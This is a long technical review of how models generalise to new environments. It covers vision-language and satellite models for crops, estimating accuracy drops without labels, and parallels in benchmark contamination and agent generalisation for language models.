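A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model, so a user can move it to a new crop by changing the question. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such models can replace specialist ones. The updated version covers eight models whose weights anyone can download, each small enough to run on a single graphics card with 48 GB of memory. The results provide little evidence about the largest commercial models, which might do better.

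The team asked three questions about each classification photo. The first was multiple choice, with wrong options from the photo's own dataset, such as other tomato diseases. The second was also multiple choice, but its wrong options came from other datasets, such as diseases of other crops. The third was open-ended. For comparison, the team trained a small YOLO11 network on ten labelled images per class.

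| Test | Best vision-language model | YOLO11 | Random answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, options from other datasets | 54.9% | 77.3% | 16.9% |
| Multiple choice, options from the same dataset | 49.7% | 77.3% | 17.8% |
| Open question | 35.6% | 77.3% | 20.8% |
| Drawing boxes, detection datasets | 24.7% | 37.5% | |
| Drawing boxes, segmentation datasets | 30.6% | 51.4% | |

YOLO11 has one classification score because it receives only the image. It also kept its margin when trained on five images per class. But "ten images per class" understates the amount of labelling, since the team trained one network on all the classification datasets together, with about 18,250 images.

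A more important caveat is that YOLO11 was trained and tested on different photos from the same datasets, so 77.3% is its accuracy in familiar conditions. The vision-language models had no such advantage. On a new farm, their scores might change little, whereas YOLO11's would probably drop. The benchmark shows that a user with a few labelled local images should train a small network, but not which tool to choose for a field with no labels. Training YOLO11 on some datasets and testing it on others with the same classes could answer that.

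Weeds seem especially hard for these models. *AgroBench* (2025), a set of agronomist-annotated questions covering 203 crops and 682 diseases, found that most open models performed close to random guessing at weed identification.

### How the question changes the score

In the 372-dataset benchmark, every model scored between 12 and 28 points lower on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice questions with options from other datasets. The order of the tasks by score also changed. Averaged over the models, species identification fell from 50.0% to 14.6%, but judging ripeness and quality rose from 37.1% to 39.5%, because words such as "ripe" turn up naturally in a description. A farmer who photographs a sick plant has no list of options, so the open-ended score is a better guide to how well a model would work for that farmer.

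Multiple-choice scores also depend on how often the right answer is missing from the list. In 30% of questions, the researchers removed it and made "None of the above" correct. If *w* is the share of such questions, then

accuracy = (1 − *w*) × accuracy when the answer is listed + *w* × accuracy when it is missing.

Suppose model A scores 60% when the correct answer is listed and 30% when it is missing, while model B scores 50% and 55%. If missing-answer questions get a weight *w* of 10%, A leads by 57.0 to 50.5. With the same answers, B leads by 51.5 to 51.0 at 30% and by 52.5 to 45.0 at 50%. In the real data, moving *w* from 30% to 10% or 50% changed scores by up to 7.7 points and reordered the top models. When the correct answer was missing and the other options were plausible ones from the same dataset, five of the eight models picked a wrong option more often than "None of the above".

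Scores on open answers also depend on how they are graded. Matching the words of the answer to the label gave scores 4.7 to 17.4 points higher than using a language model as a judge. Word matching accepted "early blight" for target spot, a different tomato disease, and rejected "okra" where the label was "Ladies finger". The judge, Gemma-4-31B, was one of the eight models under test. On answers it had graded differently under earlier versions of its instructions, it agreed with a human 79% of the time.

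### Good features, wrong names

The low open scores could mean that the image encoder misses the symptoms or that the language model can't name them. In *Vision-language models see more about agriculture than they report*, Ranario, Smith and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to distinguish these explanations. They froze the image encoder and trained a single layer on labelled photos to predict the class from the encoder's features. A layer that simple can succeed only if the features already separate the classes well.

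The probe reached a macro F1 of 0.68 for diseases and 0.78 for species with Gemma-4-31B's encoder, close to DINOv3's 0.67 and 0.82. When asked open-ended questions, the full model correctly named 29.7% of diseases and 19.5% of species. The comparison favors the probe, which learned from labelled photos and chose from a fixed set of classes, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of the full model's failure lies in connecting the image to the right name. This doesn't hold for every model, since the encoder of the smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored only 0.09 to 0.13.

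Better prompts closed little of the gap. The researchers wrote a checklist of the observations an expert would make and had the model work through it before answering.

| Method | Disease | Pest or damage | Quality | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 29.7% | 18.5% | 40.3% | 19.5% |
| Checklist | 23.0% | 11.1% | 35.9% | 18.9% |
| Several checklist answers, best one chosen by the model | 29.5% | 17.3% | 40.7% | 19.9% |
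| Notes from earlier mistakes | 30.2% | 21.6% | 41.4% | 17.2% |

The checklist alone made every score worse. For the last row, the model reviewed its answers on other labelled photos and wrote itself a guide, which the researchers added to every later prompt. Of the disease classes in those photos, 11 improved and 8 got worse, compared with 43 and 45 of the classes not in them. The gains were mostly confined to what the labelled photos covered, which resembles the drop in specialist models. The researchers suggest letting the model look up descriptions in an outside reference, but they have not yet tested this.

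### Satellite models on an unseen island

Satellites photograph every field on Earth every few days, which makes global pretraining easier than it is for ground photos. *PLANTEUR* (Wolters, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), provides a test for globally pretrained models. In the older PASTIS benchmark, a model labels each 10-metre pixel of a satellite image series with its crop, but all of the images come from mainland France. PLANTEUR adds 2,750 image series from six French tropical territories: Réunion, Guadeloupe, Martinique, Guyane, Mayotte and Saint-Martin. As in PASTIS, the labels come from the declarations that farmers file for European subsidies. Seven classes are crops, such as sugarcane, banana and pineapple, and the eighth is background.

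The standard test uses new blocks of land, about 11 km across, in territories that also supplied training images. The harder test leaves one territory out of training and scores the model there, repeating this for five territories (Saint-Martin is too small to test on). The scores below are mIoU over the eight classes.

| Model | Pretrained on satellite data | Familiar territories | Unseen territory | Share kept |
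|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlmoEarth v1.2, fine-tuned | yes | 40.8 | 25.3 | 62% |
| OlmoEarth v1.3, frozen, 128 features | yes | 36.9 | 24.1 | 65% |
| Tessera v2, frozen | yes | 34.2 | 18.9 | 55% |
| AlphaEarth Foundations, frozen | yes | 27.7 | 15.8 | 57% |
| TSViT | no | 36.3 | 21.1 | 58% |
| U-TAE | no | 35.8 | 21.6 | 60% |
| Labelling everything background | | 10.1 | 10.5 | |

OlmoEarth, Ai2's own model, led both tests. It beat the best model trained from scratch by 4.5 points in familiar territories and 3.7 in an unseen one, so pretraining raised both scores without narrowing the gap between them. An appendix table gives the fine-tuned OlmoEarth 23.9 on unseen territories for what looks like the same set-up, which would cut its lead there to 2.3 points. Global pretraining did not guarantee a lead, since three of the six pretrained models that Wolters and colleagues fine-tuned scored below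 TSViT in familiar territories.

Ai2's October 2026 announcement, *A crop-mapping benchmark for the tropics*, puts the loss on an unseen island at roughly half. The table gives 35% to 45%, and even that probably overstates the effect of unfamiliarity, because the scoring counts a crop that doesn't grow on an island as a zero. An island with five of the eight classes therefore can't score above 62.5, while the standard test pools all the territories and contains every class. The problem is worst on Mayotte, where more than 99% of test pixels are background and every model scored about 12.4, the same as labelling everything background. A fairer baseline would score the models trained on all the territories on each island separately.

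Pretraining helped most when labels were scarce, as it had for wheat diseases. With ten labelled pixels per class, the fine-tuned OlmoEarth scored 22.1, while TSViT scored 9.7, which is no better than labelling every pixel as background. With 1,000 pixels per class, OlmoEarth scored 28.4 and TSViT 27.4.

### More environments or more images?

So far, relevant pretraining images have helped more than a large number of general ones. Han and colleagues also pretrained their largest model from random weights on only the wheat images. It scored 74.6 on wheat organs and 88.4 on crop types, while DINOv2, pretrained on about 57 times as many images but few of crops, scored 70.6 and 78.4. Continuing to pretrain DINOv2 on the wheat images raised its scores to 76.5 and 90.7, so the general images also helped.

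It is harder to tell whether relevant images should come from many environments. *A100* pretrained a model on 3 million images of more than 100 crops, about as many images as FoMo4Wheat used but far more varied. When both models had 1% of the labels for identifying 32 crops, the *A100* model scored more than 14 points higher. That is a poor test of breadth across environments, because FoMo4Wheat had seen only one of those crops and the two networks have different designs. On PlantDoc's web photos, pretraining on farm images gave a gain of 4.3 points over pretraining the same network on everyday photographs.

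A small collection can also be enough to help. In *AgriField-40K*, Tzouras, Pegios and Nalpantidis (2026) gathered about 40,000 field images from 17 sources, thinning out near-identical video frames. They then continued pretraining a general model on these images, updating only small added modules, which improved results on classification, segmentation and detection. They did not compare their set with a larger, less varied one.

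Adding data from other environments can even hurt performance if it far outnumbers data from the relevant ones. When Wolters and colleagues added all of the mainland French images to 100 labelled tropical pixels per class, AlphaEarth Foundations' score fell by 8 points. When they used equal numbers of pixels per class from each source, its score hardly changed, and OlmoEarth's rose by 1 to 3 points.

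A direct experiment would be to pretrain the same network twice, each time on, say, 200,000 wheat images, once from three sites and once from 27, and test both versions at sites used in neither run. FoMo4Wheat's collection is large enough for this, and the experiment would take much less compute than the original run, which took eight days on 48 graphics cards.

### Were the test images in the pretraining data?

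Some of the images in FoMo4Wheat's disease task were probably also in its pretraining data. Han and colleagues built the task from five public collections, including CerealConv, a set of British and Irish wheat photos that also contributed 19,159 images to pretraining. Pretraining used no labels, so the model can't have memorized the diagnoses, but it may have learned features that suit those particular photos. This overlap could explain part of the 4 to 10 point margin on the disease task, and rerunning the task without CerealConv would show how much.

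The pretraining images may also overlap with the wheat head dataset. They include 4,939 photographs from Gatton in 2015, and the wheat head dataset has images from the same station and year, though the competition's final test does not. Overlap is less of a risk for the rice tasks, because the pretraining images are all of wheat.

*A100* removed its test images from the pretraining set, but it identified duplicates by file name and file size, which would miss a resized or re-saved copy. It also split its crop photos at random, image by image, so a photo of the same field taken seconds after a test image could have been in pretraining or among the labelled examples. Tzouras and colleagues avoided the second problem within their own collection by keeping each image sequence on one side of the split.

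The 372 datasets are public, so the web data used to train the vision-language models probably included some of them, though this is hard to check. Such overlap would tend to raise the models' scores, so it can't explain why they are low, but it could favour one model over another.

A model pretrained on satellite images of the whole globe may well have processed unlabelled images of Réunion. That would be fair, since a future user's fields have also been photographed from orbit. But PLANTEUR's labels are from 2019, and a model pretrained on images from that year may have an advantage that it would lose in the next season. Testing the model on the same islands, with labels from a year after its pretraining data ends, would measure this advantage.

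## Can the size of the drop be predicted before deployment?

The size of the drop can be predicted only roughly. Scores in familiar environments often show which of several models will do best in a new one, but not how far their scores will fall. On cowpea, a measure of how much the new images differed from the training images separated small drops from large ones but ranked the large ones poorly. Methods that estimate a detector's score using only its output on unlabelled images have come within a few points on some traffic datasets but missed by more than 10 points in other set-ups. Testing at many held-out sites gives a fair estimate of the average drop, but with the 21 wheat sessions in WILDS, the predicted range for the next session is still about 35 points wide.

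### Familiar scores and the line

The easiest predictor to obtain is the score a model already has on familiar test data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared it with accuracy on unfamiliar data for more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. On many pairs of datasets, the models fell almost exactly on a line of the form

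Φ⁻¹(accuracy in the new place) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b.

The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. For 162 classifiers of satellite images, tested on images from later years than their training data, the line had an R² of 0.984. For wildlife photos from cameras at new locations, R² was 0.88 for pretrained networks and 0.54 for networks trained from scratch. Training a network for longer, changing its size or giving it more images from the same source usually moved it along the line.

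The line is useful for choosing a model, but *a* and *b* depend on the new place. The example below sets *a* to 1 and compares two invented places.

| Familiar accuracy | New place with b = −0.5 | New place with b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63% | 44% |
| 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 95% | 87% | 74% |

The model with 95% is the best choice in both places, but its drop is 8 points in one and 21 in the other, and a user can't tell from the familiar scores which place they have. Estimating *a* and *b* normally requires labelled images from the new place, and a breeder who has those can measure the drop directly. In the weed study, the soybean detector scored higher on soybean than the cotton detector did on cotton, but it fell to single digits when tested on cotton. The cotton detector scored higher on soybean than on its own crop.

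Accuracy on new data does not always have a linear relationship with accuracy on familiar data. Miller and colleagues trained networks to recognize tumours on microscope slides and tested them on slides from another hospital. Among networks with 95% accuracy on familiar data, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Strong data augmentation reduced this spread but did not remove it.

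Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested more than 31,000 networks on 172 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. The networks' scores on the two datasets had a linear relationship in only some of the pairs. In others, networks with nearly the same familiar score had very different unfamiliar scores, all the networks failed on the unfamiliar dataset, or the two scores were unrelated. They found no pair in which higher familiar scores systematically went with lower unfamiliar ones, so picking the model with the best familiar score is still a sensible default.

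Many plant disease classifiers reach about 99% on PlantVillage, so they probably often belong to the group with nearly identical scores on familiar data. Ho-Lam and Nguyen trained small networks to imitate a larger one under several settings. The setting with the best validation score on PlantVillage was not the best on PlantDoc, although the differences on PlantDoc were small.

A study of peach leaves shows that a drop is likely in a new orchard, but its test set was too small to show whether the networks ranked in the same order there. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification*, Cánovas-Rodríguez, González-Illán and colleagues (2026) trained 14 networks on 1,366 leaves from public photos and tested them on leaves from one Spanish orchard. Twelve of the networks lost accuracy, and the average loss over all 14 was 0.21 in macro F1, about a quarter of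 their score. But the orchard test set was a fifth of 180 leaves, or about 36, and only one or two of those showed insect damage. With macro F1 averaged over the orchard's four classes, one such leaf could change a network's score by up to 0.25.

### The distance between old and new images

If a new field's photographs look much like the training photographs, we would expect a small drop. Theory supports part of this expectation. Miller and colleagues summarize older results in the form

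|familiar accuracy − new accuracy| ≤ d,

where *d* is a distance between the two distributions of images and labels. If *d* is 0.02, accuracy can change by at most 2 points. If *d* is 0.6, it can change by anything from nothing to 60 points. A small distance therefore guarantees a small drop, but a large distance guarantees nothing.

Researchers have looked for a tighter relationship in practice. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) estimated a classifier's accuracy from the difference between its training images and a set of unlabelled ones. Kamangir and colleagues measured such differences for their cowpea experiments. They passed every image through DINOv2, which turns it into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and calculated two distances:

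centroid shift = ‖μ_train − μ_new‖

Wasserstein distance = (1/D) Σ W₁(train_k, new_k)

Here μ is the average embedding of a set of images, D is the number of values in an embedding, and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance for the *k*-th value, which is summed over all D values. The Wasserstein measure can detect changes that the centroid shift misses. If one value is 4, 4, 6 and 6 in four training images and 0, 0, 10 and 10 in four new ones, both averages are 5, so that value adds nothing to the centroid shift, but its Wasserstein distance is 4.

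Kamangir and colleagues also compared brightness, noise, contrast and sharpness (how abruptly the brightness changes between neighbouring pixels). They normalized the measures, plotted the embedding measures on one radar chart and the four image statistics on another, and used the combined area of the two shapes as the size of the shift. The table lists the ten flower experiments from the largest shift to the smallest.

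| What was new | Training images | Size of shift | Drop in mAP@50 | Rank of shift | Rank of drop | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site and genotypes | Kearney | 2.043 | 15.5 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Site and genotypes | Davis | 1.612 | 25.7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Site | Kearney | 1.263 | 9.0 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| Site | Davis | 1.065 | 24.6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Year and genotypes | 2023 | 0.768 | 13.2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
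| Year and genotypes | 2022 | 0.538 | 17.7 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Year | 2023 | 0.452 | 11.8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Year | 2022 | 0.329 | 10.6 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Genotypes | all four environments | 0.038 | 1.7 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Nothing | all four environments | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings match. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The squared differences add up to 50, so with ten experiments the correlation is

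1 − 6 × 50 / (10 × 99) = 0.70.

That looks useful, but the last two rows contribute much of it. Over the eight experiments with a new site or year, the sum is still 50 and the correlation is

1 − 6 × 50 / (8 × 63) = 0.40.

Two unrelated rankings of eight items would correlate at least this strongly, positively or negatively, about a third of the time. For pods, the correlation is 0.56 over all ten experiments and 0.14 over those eight. The measure separates small shifts from large ones, but a breeder could do that without analysing any images, by checking whether the site or year is new.

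Using only one of the two charts doesn't help consistently. These are the correlations over the eight experiments:

| Measure of shift | Flowers | Pods |
|---|---|---|
| Both charts | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Embeddings only | −0.17 | 0.38 |
| Brightness, noise, contrast and sharpness only | 0.63 | −0.17 |

The image statistics predict the drop fairly well for flowers but not for pods, while the embeddings predict it fairly well for pods but not for flowers. This difference could be due to chance, because there are only eight experiments for each organ and their results are noisy.

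The embedding distances also do not match the drops. Both embedding formulas give the same result when the training and new images are swapped, but the flower detector's drop was much larger when it was trained on Davis images and tested on Kearney images than when the sites were reversed. The published embedding areas do differ by direction, perhaps because the chart also includes changes in variance, but the area is larger for Kearney to Davis (0.73 against 0.22), which had the smaller drop.

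The area is an awkward summary because it depends on products of neighbouring values on the chart. If brightness were the only one of the four statistics to change, the area would be zero. Reporting each distance separately would avoid this problem.

Kamangir and colleagues suggest using these measures to identify difficult deployments before retraining. The results support using them to warn that something has changed, but not to estimate how much performance will drop. Kamangir and colleagues also call a smaller distance "necessary but not sufficient" for better transfer from rendered images to real ones. Even "necessary" seems too strong, because the high-dynamic-range images worked well despite their greater distance.

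### Confidence and agreement on unlabelled images

A model's answers on the new images may also reveal a drop, even without labels. Most models attach a confidence to each answer, and *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) uses those confidences to estimate accuracy. Its method uses labelled familiar images to choose a confidence cut-off, so that the share of those images above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new images above the same cut-off is the estimated accuracy in the new place. For example, if a classifier is right on 800 of 1,000 familiar images and 800 of them have a confidence above 0.62, the cut-off is 0.62. If only 550 of 1,000 new images are above it, the estimate is 55%.

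Agreement-based methods compare the predictions of several models trained on the same data. If two classifiers give different answers for an image, at least one is wrong, so frequent disagreement on the new images is a sign of low accuracy. On some datasets, agreement also follows a line with nearly the same slope and intercept as the line for accuracy, so the missing *a* and *b* could be estimated without labels.

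Confidence and agreement between models are both misleading when the models make the same mistakes. Two disease classifiers that associate a grey background with blight would both label a healthy leaf in front of grey soil as diseased, with high confidence. Wheat detectors may have this problem too, since all three detectors that the competition organizers compared did poorly on roughly the same sessions.

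Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten label-free methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' predicted and true performance, and counted a method as effective if it exceeded 0.7. Six of the datasets show the range of results:

| Dataset | What changed | Confidence cut-off | Agreement | Effective methods, of 10 |
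|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | artificial noise, blur and similar faults | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| FMoW | satellite images from other times and regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| iWildCam | wildlife cameras at new locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| TerraInc | wildlife cameras at new locations | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | slides from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | birds on unusual backgrounds | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |

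The wildlife cameras are probably the closest match to moving a crop camera to a new field, because the task stays the same while the place, light and background change. No method was effective on either wildlife camera dataset. The results on satellite images are more encouraging for crop mapping, but the correlation of 0.96 means only that the method identified the better models for one new place. The test did not measure whether the method could tell an easy place from a hard one.

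Many of these methods also assume that the relation between image and label stays the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this assumption for importance weighting, which estimates accuracy by giving more weight to the labelled images that most resemble the new ones. The assumption would fail if, for example, yellow leaves usually meant a nitrogen shortage in the old region and a virus in the new one. Importance weighting also works poorly when none of the labelled images resemble those from the new field.

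### Estimating a detector's score

Detectors are harder to assess than classifiers because they have to locate objects as well as recognize them. In *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024), Yang, Wang and colleagues ran each image through a detector twice, setting some of the network's internal features to zero at random the second time. They matched the boxes from the two runs and measured their overlap. If the boxes barely moved, the detector was usually accurate on that kind of image.

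To predict a detector's mAP from this stability, the researchers altered images from nine labelled datasets, fitted a line relating stability to mAP, and applied it to a tenth dataset. They repeated this with each dataset as the unseen one. The table gives the average error in points, using a stricter version of mAP than mAP@50. The first row is the error from guessing the average score of the other datasets, calculated from the researchers' published true scores.

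| Method | Vehicles, 10 datasets | Pedestrians, 9 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the average of the other datasets | 4.99 | 5.84 |
| Average confidence | 7.60 | 4.13 |
| Confidence cut-off | 4.46 | 4.13 |
| Distance between image features | 7.02 | 3.76 |
| Box stability | 2.25 | 3.29 |

For vehicles, average confidence and feature distance predicted the score less accurately than the guess, and average confidence was off by 31 points on one traffic dataset. Box stability had less than half the error of the guess. For pedestrians, every method beat the guess, and box stability was only slightly better than the others.

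How accurately box stability predicted performance depended heavily on how the researchers had altered the images used to fit the line. In *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025) repeated the vehicle test with the same kind of detector. The predictions were off by 3.1 points on average when they fitted the line to images with changes such as rotation and altered colours, and by 13.5 points when they used images with noise, blur, fog and compression.

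Yoo and colleagues' method uses the many overlapping boxes that a detector proposes before it discards duplicates. A confident box surrounded by other confident boxes is probably right, while several weak boxes in the same spot often mean that no object is there. In the version with noise and blur, this method reduced the error from 13.5 to 6.6 points. For mAP@50, the score used in the cowpea and weed studies, the error was 10.2 points, compared with 22.8 for box stability. An error of 10 points is about as large as the whole drop for cowpea flower detectors in a new year.

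These tests used traffic scenes and pedestrians, not crops. The wheat dataset would allow a direct test because all its sessions are already labelled. Someone could fit the line to the true scores of 20 of the 21 WILDS test sessions, predict the score on the remaining one, and repeat this for each session. This would test the method on real fields instead of artificial fog and blur, though 20 points are few for fitting a line.

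### A crop map with misplaced confidence

The best test of model confidence on crops so far involves satellite maps. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a public model with about 600 million parameters that uses images from three dates to assign each pixel to one of 13 classes, such as corn or forest. The model was pretrained on satellite images from around the world, then trained on about 5,000 labelled samples from the United States. When it was run without changes at 37 places in 12 countries, its average accuracy was 65% in the United States and 40% in Europe.

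Eight paired comparisons kept the location fixed and changed only the dates of the images. When the dates did not match the local growing season, accuracy collapsed but the model's confidence stayed high. In the affected scenes, the model confidently labeled 12% to 51% of the area, and almost all of those labels were wrong. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose in seven of the eight pairs.

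Entropy from Monte Carlo dropout was a better signal. This method runs the model several times on one image with random parts switched off, and the entropy of the results measures how uncertain the combined prediction is. The entropy registered the shift in all eight pairs, but the pairs compared right and wrong dates at the same place. A user with only one set of images needs a threshold that works everywhere, and eight pairs are too few to establish one. Higher entropy also doesn't measure how many points of accuracy the model has lost.

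Kolluru and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent decline between continents came from mismatched dates. This suggests that users could simply compare the image dates with a local crop calendar before running the model. Doing so could have revealed the problem when the confidence scores did not.

### How many environments to hold out

The most direct way to estimate how much a model's accuracy will drop in new environments is to test it in several environments it was not trained on. Wenzel and colleagues compared ways of predicting a network's accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset and found that the best predictor was its accuracy on other unfamiliar datasets, ahead of its accuracy on familiar data.

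The 21 wheat sessions in WILDS show how many such environments a useful estimate takes. Their gaps, the points lost by not training on images from the session, average 13.7 with a standard deviation *s* of 8.3. With *n* sessions, a 95% interval for the average gap is

average ± t × s / √n,

where *t* is a multiplier that corrects for small samples (2.09 for 21 sessions). An interval for the gap in one further session has to include the variation between sessions as well:

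average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n).

The next table shows how wide both intervals would be if the standard deviation stayed at 8.3.

| Held-out sessions | Average gap, in points | Gap in the next session, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±20.5 | ±41.0 |
| 5 | ±10.2 | ±25.1 |
| 10 | ±5.9 | ±19.6 |
| 21 | ±3.8 | ±17.6 |
| 40 | ±2.6 | ±16.9 |

About 13 sessions would be enough to estimate the average gap to within 5 points, which fits the wheat organizers' advice to test on 10 to 15 domains. An estimate from three sessions is nearly useless. But adding sessions hardly improves the prediction for the next field. All 21 sessions put its gap between −4 and 31 points, and even hundreds would leave a margin of about 16 points either way.

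These intervals are too narrow because they treat the sessions as independent. The 21 sessions cover only seven locations, and nine of them come from Gatton. Averaging the gaps within each location first gives a mean of 13.2 points, with an interval of ±7.2 instead of ±3.8. A team with a fixed budget should therefore add new locations before adding more dates at the same location.

A breeder may care less about the gap than about accuracy in the next field, which also depends on how hard that field's images are. The European detector's accuracy averaged 49.6% across the 21 sessions, with a standard deviation of 16.8 points, so the same formula gives a predicted range of 14% to 86% for another session.

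Labelling some images from the new field narrows that range much faster than adding old sessions. If accuracy varied between images with a standard deviation of 20 points, 25 randomly chosen images would give the field's average to within about 8 points. Labelling 25 wheat images would take about three hours, and the estimate would apply only to that session.

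## Which findings hold for general-purpose models?

Three of the main findings from crop data also hold for general-purpose models, and two hold in part. General-purpose models, such as large language models, learn from broad data and are used for many tasks. Some work as agents, which act in several steps, for example by operating a web browser or editing code. The table gives a verdict on each finding and the strongest result against it.

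| Finding on crops | Outside agriculture | Strongest contrary result |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on familiar data overstate accuracy in new places | Holds, but the size of the drop is uncertain | Ten benchmark scores predict a new model's other scores to within 4 points |
| An average hides bad environments | Holds for kinds of task | The best model was at least 89% reliable on every kind of task |
| Different models fail in the same places | Holds | At least one of 15 models answered 98% of the questions in a legal test correctly |
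| A few local labels beat elaborate methods | Holds in part, mainly for predicting behaviour | Forecasts from real conversations were no better overall than assuming no change |
| Varied training environments help | Holds in part | 30 selected environments beat a pool of 200 |

### Rewritten questions and new tasks

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Most benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in the training data, much as pictures of the same leaf ended up in both the training and test sets of plant disease studies.

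*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models (language models not yet trained to follow instructions) could reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input. It also found that scores on 89 coding tasks were 13.3 and 15.8 points higher than scores on versions with slightly different requirements or starting code.

Memorized solutions could explain this drop, but so could modifications that made the tasks harder. About half of the wheat detector's drop came from harder images, and the coding comparison has no control to separate the two causes. A model trained only on data from before the original tasks appeared could serve as a control. If it also scored lower on the modified tasks, that would indicate that the modifications made them harder.

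Rewording a question can change a model's answer. *The Wording Effect* (2026) tested eight models on rephrased versions of the problems in three benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Microsoft's small Phi-4 model scored 93.4% with the original wording. It solved only 38.2% of the problems under every phrasing, and 99.2% under at least one. The gap between the share solved under every phrasing and the share solved under at least one averaged 74.7 percentage points across all 24 combinations of model and benchmark.

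That gap is much larger than the loss a user would notice, because the lower figure requires a correct answer to every version. If errors are independent, a model with a 95% chance of answering any one phrasing correctly will answer all 20 phrasings correctly for only 0.95²⁰ = 36% of problems. The direction of the changes is better evidence. In all twelve combinations where the model had scored above 60%, rephrasing hurt more than it helped, so the original wording was probably easier or more familiar.

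*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with agents that is much like the cowpea one. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train small language models, each in one of five simulated environments, and then tested each model in all five. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), a household (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). The table shows average scores out of 100 for a model with 7 billion parameters.

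| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training raised the score in the training environment by 15 to 65 points, but by an average of only 3.4 points in the other four. A smaller model showed the same pattern. Unlike the wheat detector, the agents did about as well in most new environments as they had before training, because they kept the general abilities of the original language model.

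Errors in a new test can also make a drop in scores look larger than it is. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) corrected a 2024 benchmark of office tasks, changing the answer or wording of 8% of the tasks and the grading of some others. These corrections raised the same GPT-4 model's score from 49% to 57%. Doubtful labels also lower scores on PlantDoc's web photos.

The strongest evidence that familiar tests are informative comes from *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026). It used older models' scores and a new model's results on a few benchmarks to predict the new model's results on many others. For eight models released in early 2025, the median error was 6 to 12 points with one known result and 0.5 to 3.7 points with ten. This could reduce the testing a new model needs, but the method only predicts scores on other benchmarks. If leaked questions raise all of a model's scores, the scores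 will still predict one another. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) tested whether scores on commonsense benchmarks predict performance on tasks that need similar reasoning in context, and found that they did so unevenly.

### Wrong on the same few questions

The average score in the 2020 wheat contest was a poor measure of performance on most of the fields, because one Japanese site supplied 78% of the images. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in language models. They wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that require the same skill. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

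The usual score is the share of single attempts that are correct. Kelly and colleagues also calculated a stricter score, the chance that four attempts at each of a family's four questions, 16 in all, are correct. If a model answers a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four randomly chosen attempts are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With one mistake in six attempts, that is 5/15, or 33%. A family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, so this one mistake also limits the whole family to 33%.

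The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts and averaged 85.8% on the stricter score. The last four columns below break down the stricter score by task type.

| Model | Single attempt | All 16 correct | Maths and symbols | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 83.3 | 86.4 | 77.3 |
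| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 83.7 | 73.1 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 74.3 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5 | 68.9 | 93.3 | 83.7 | 62.4 | 47.9 |

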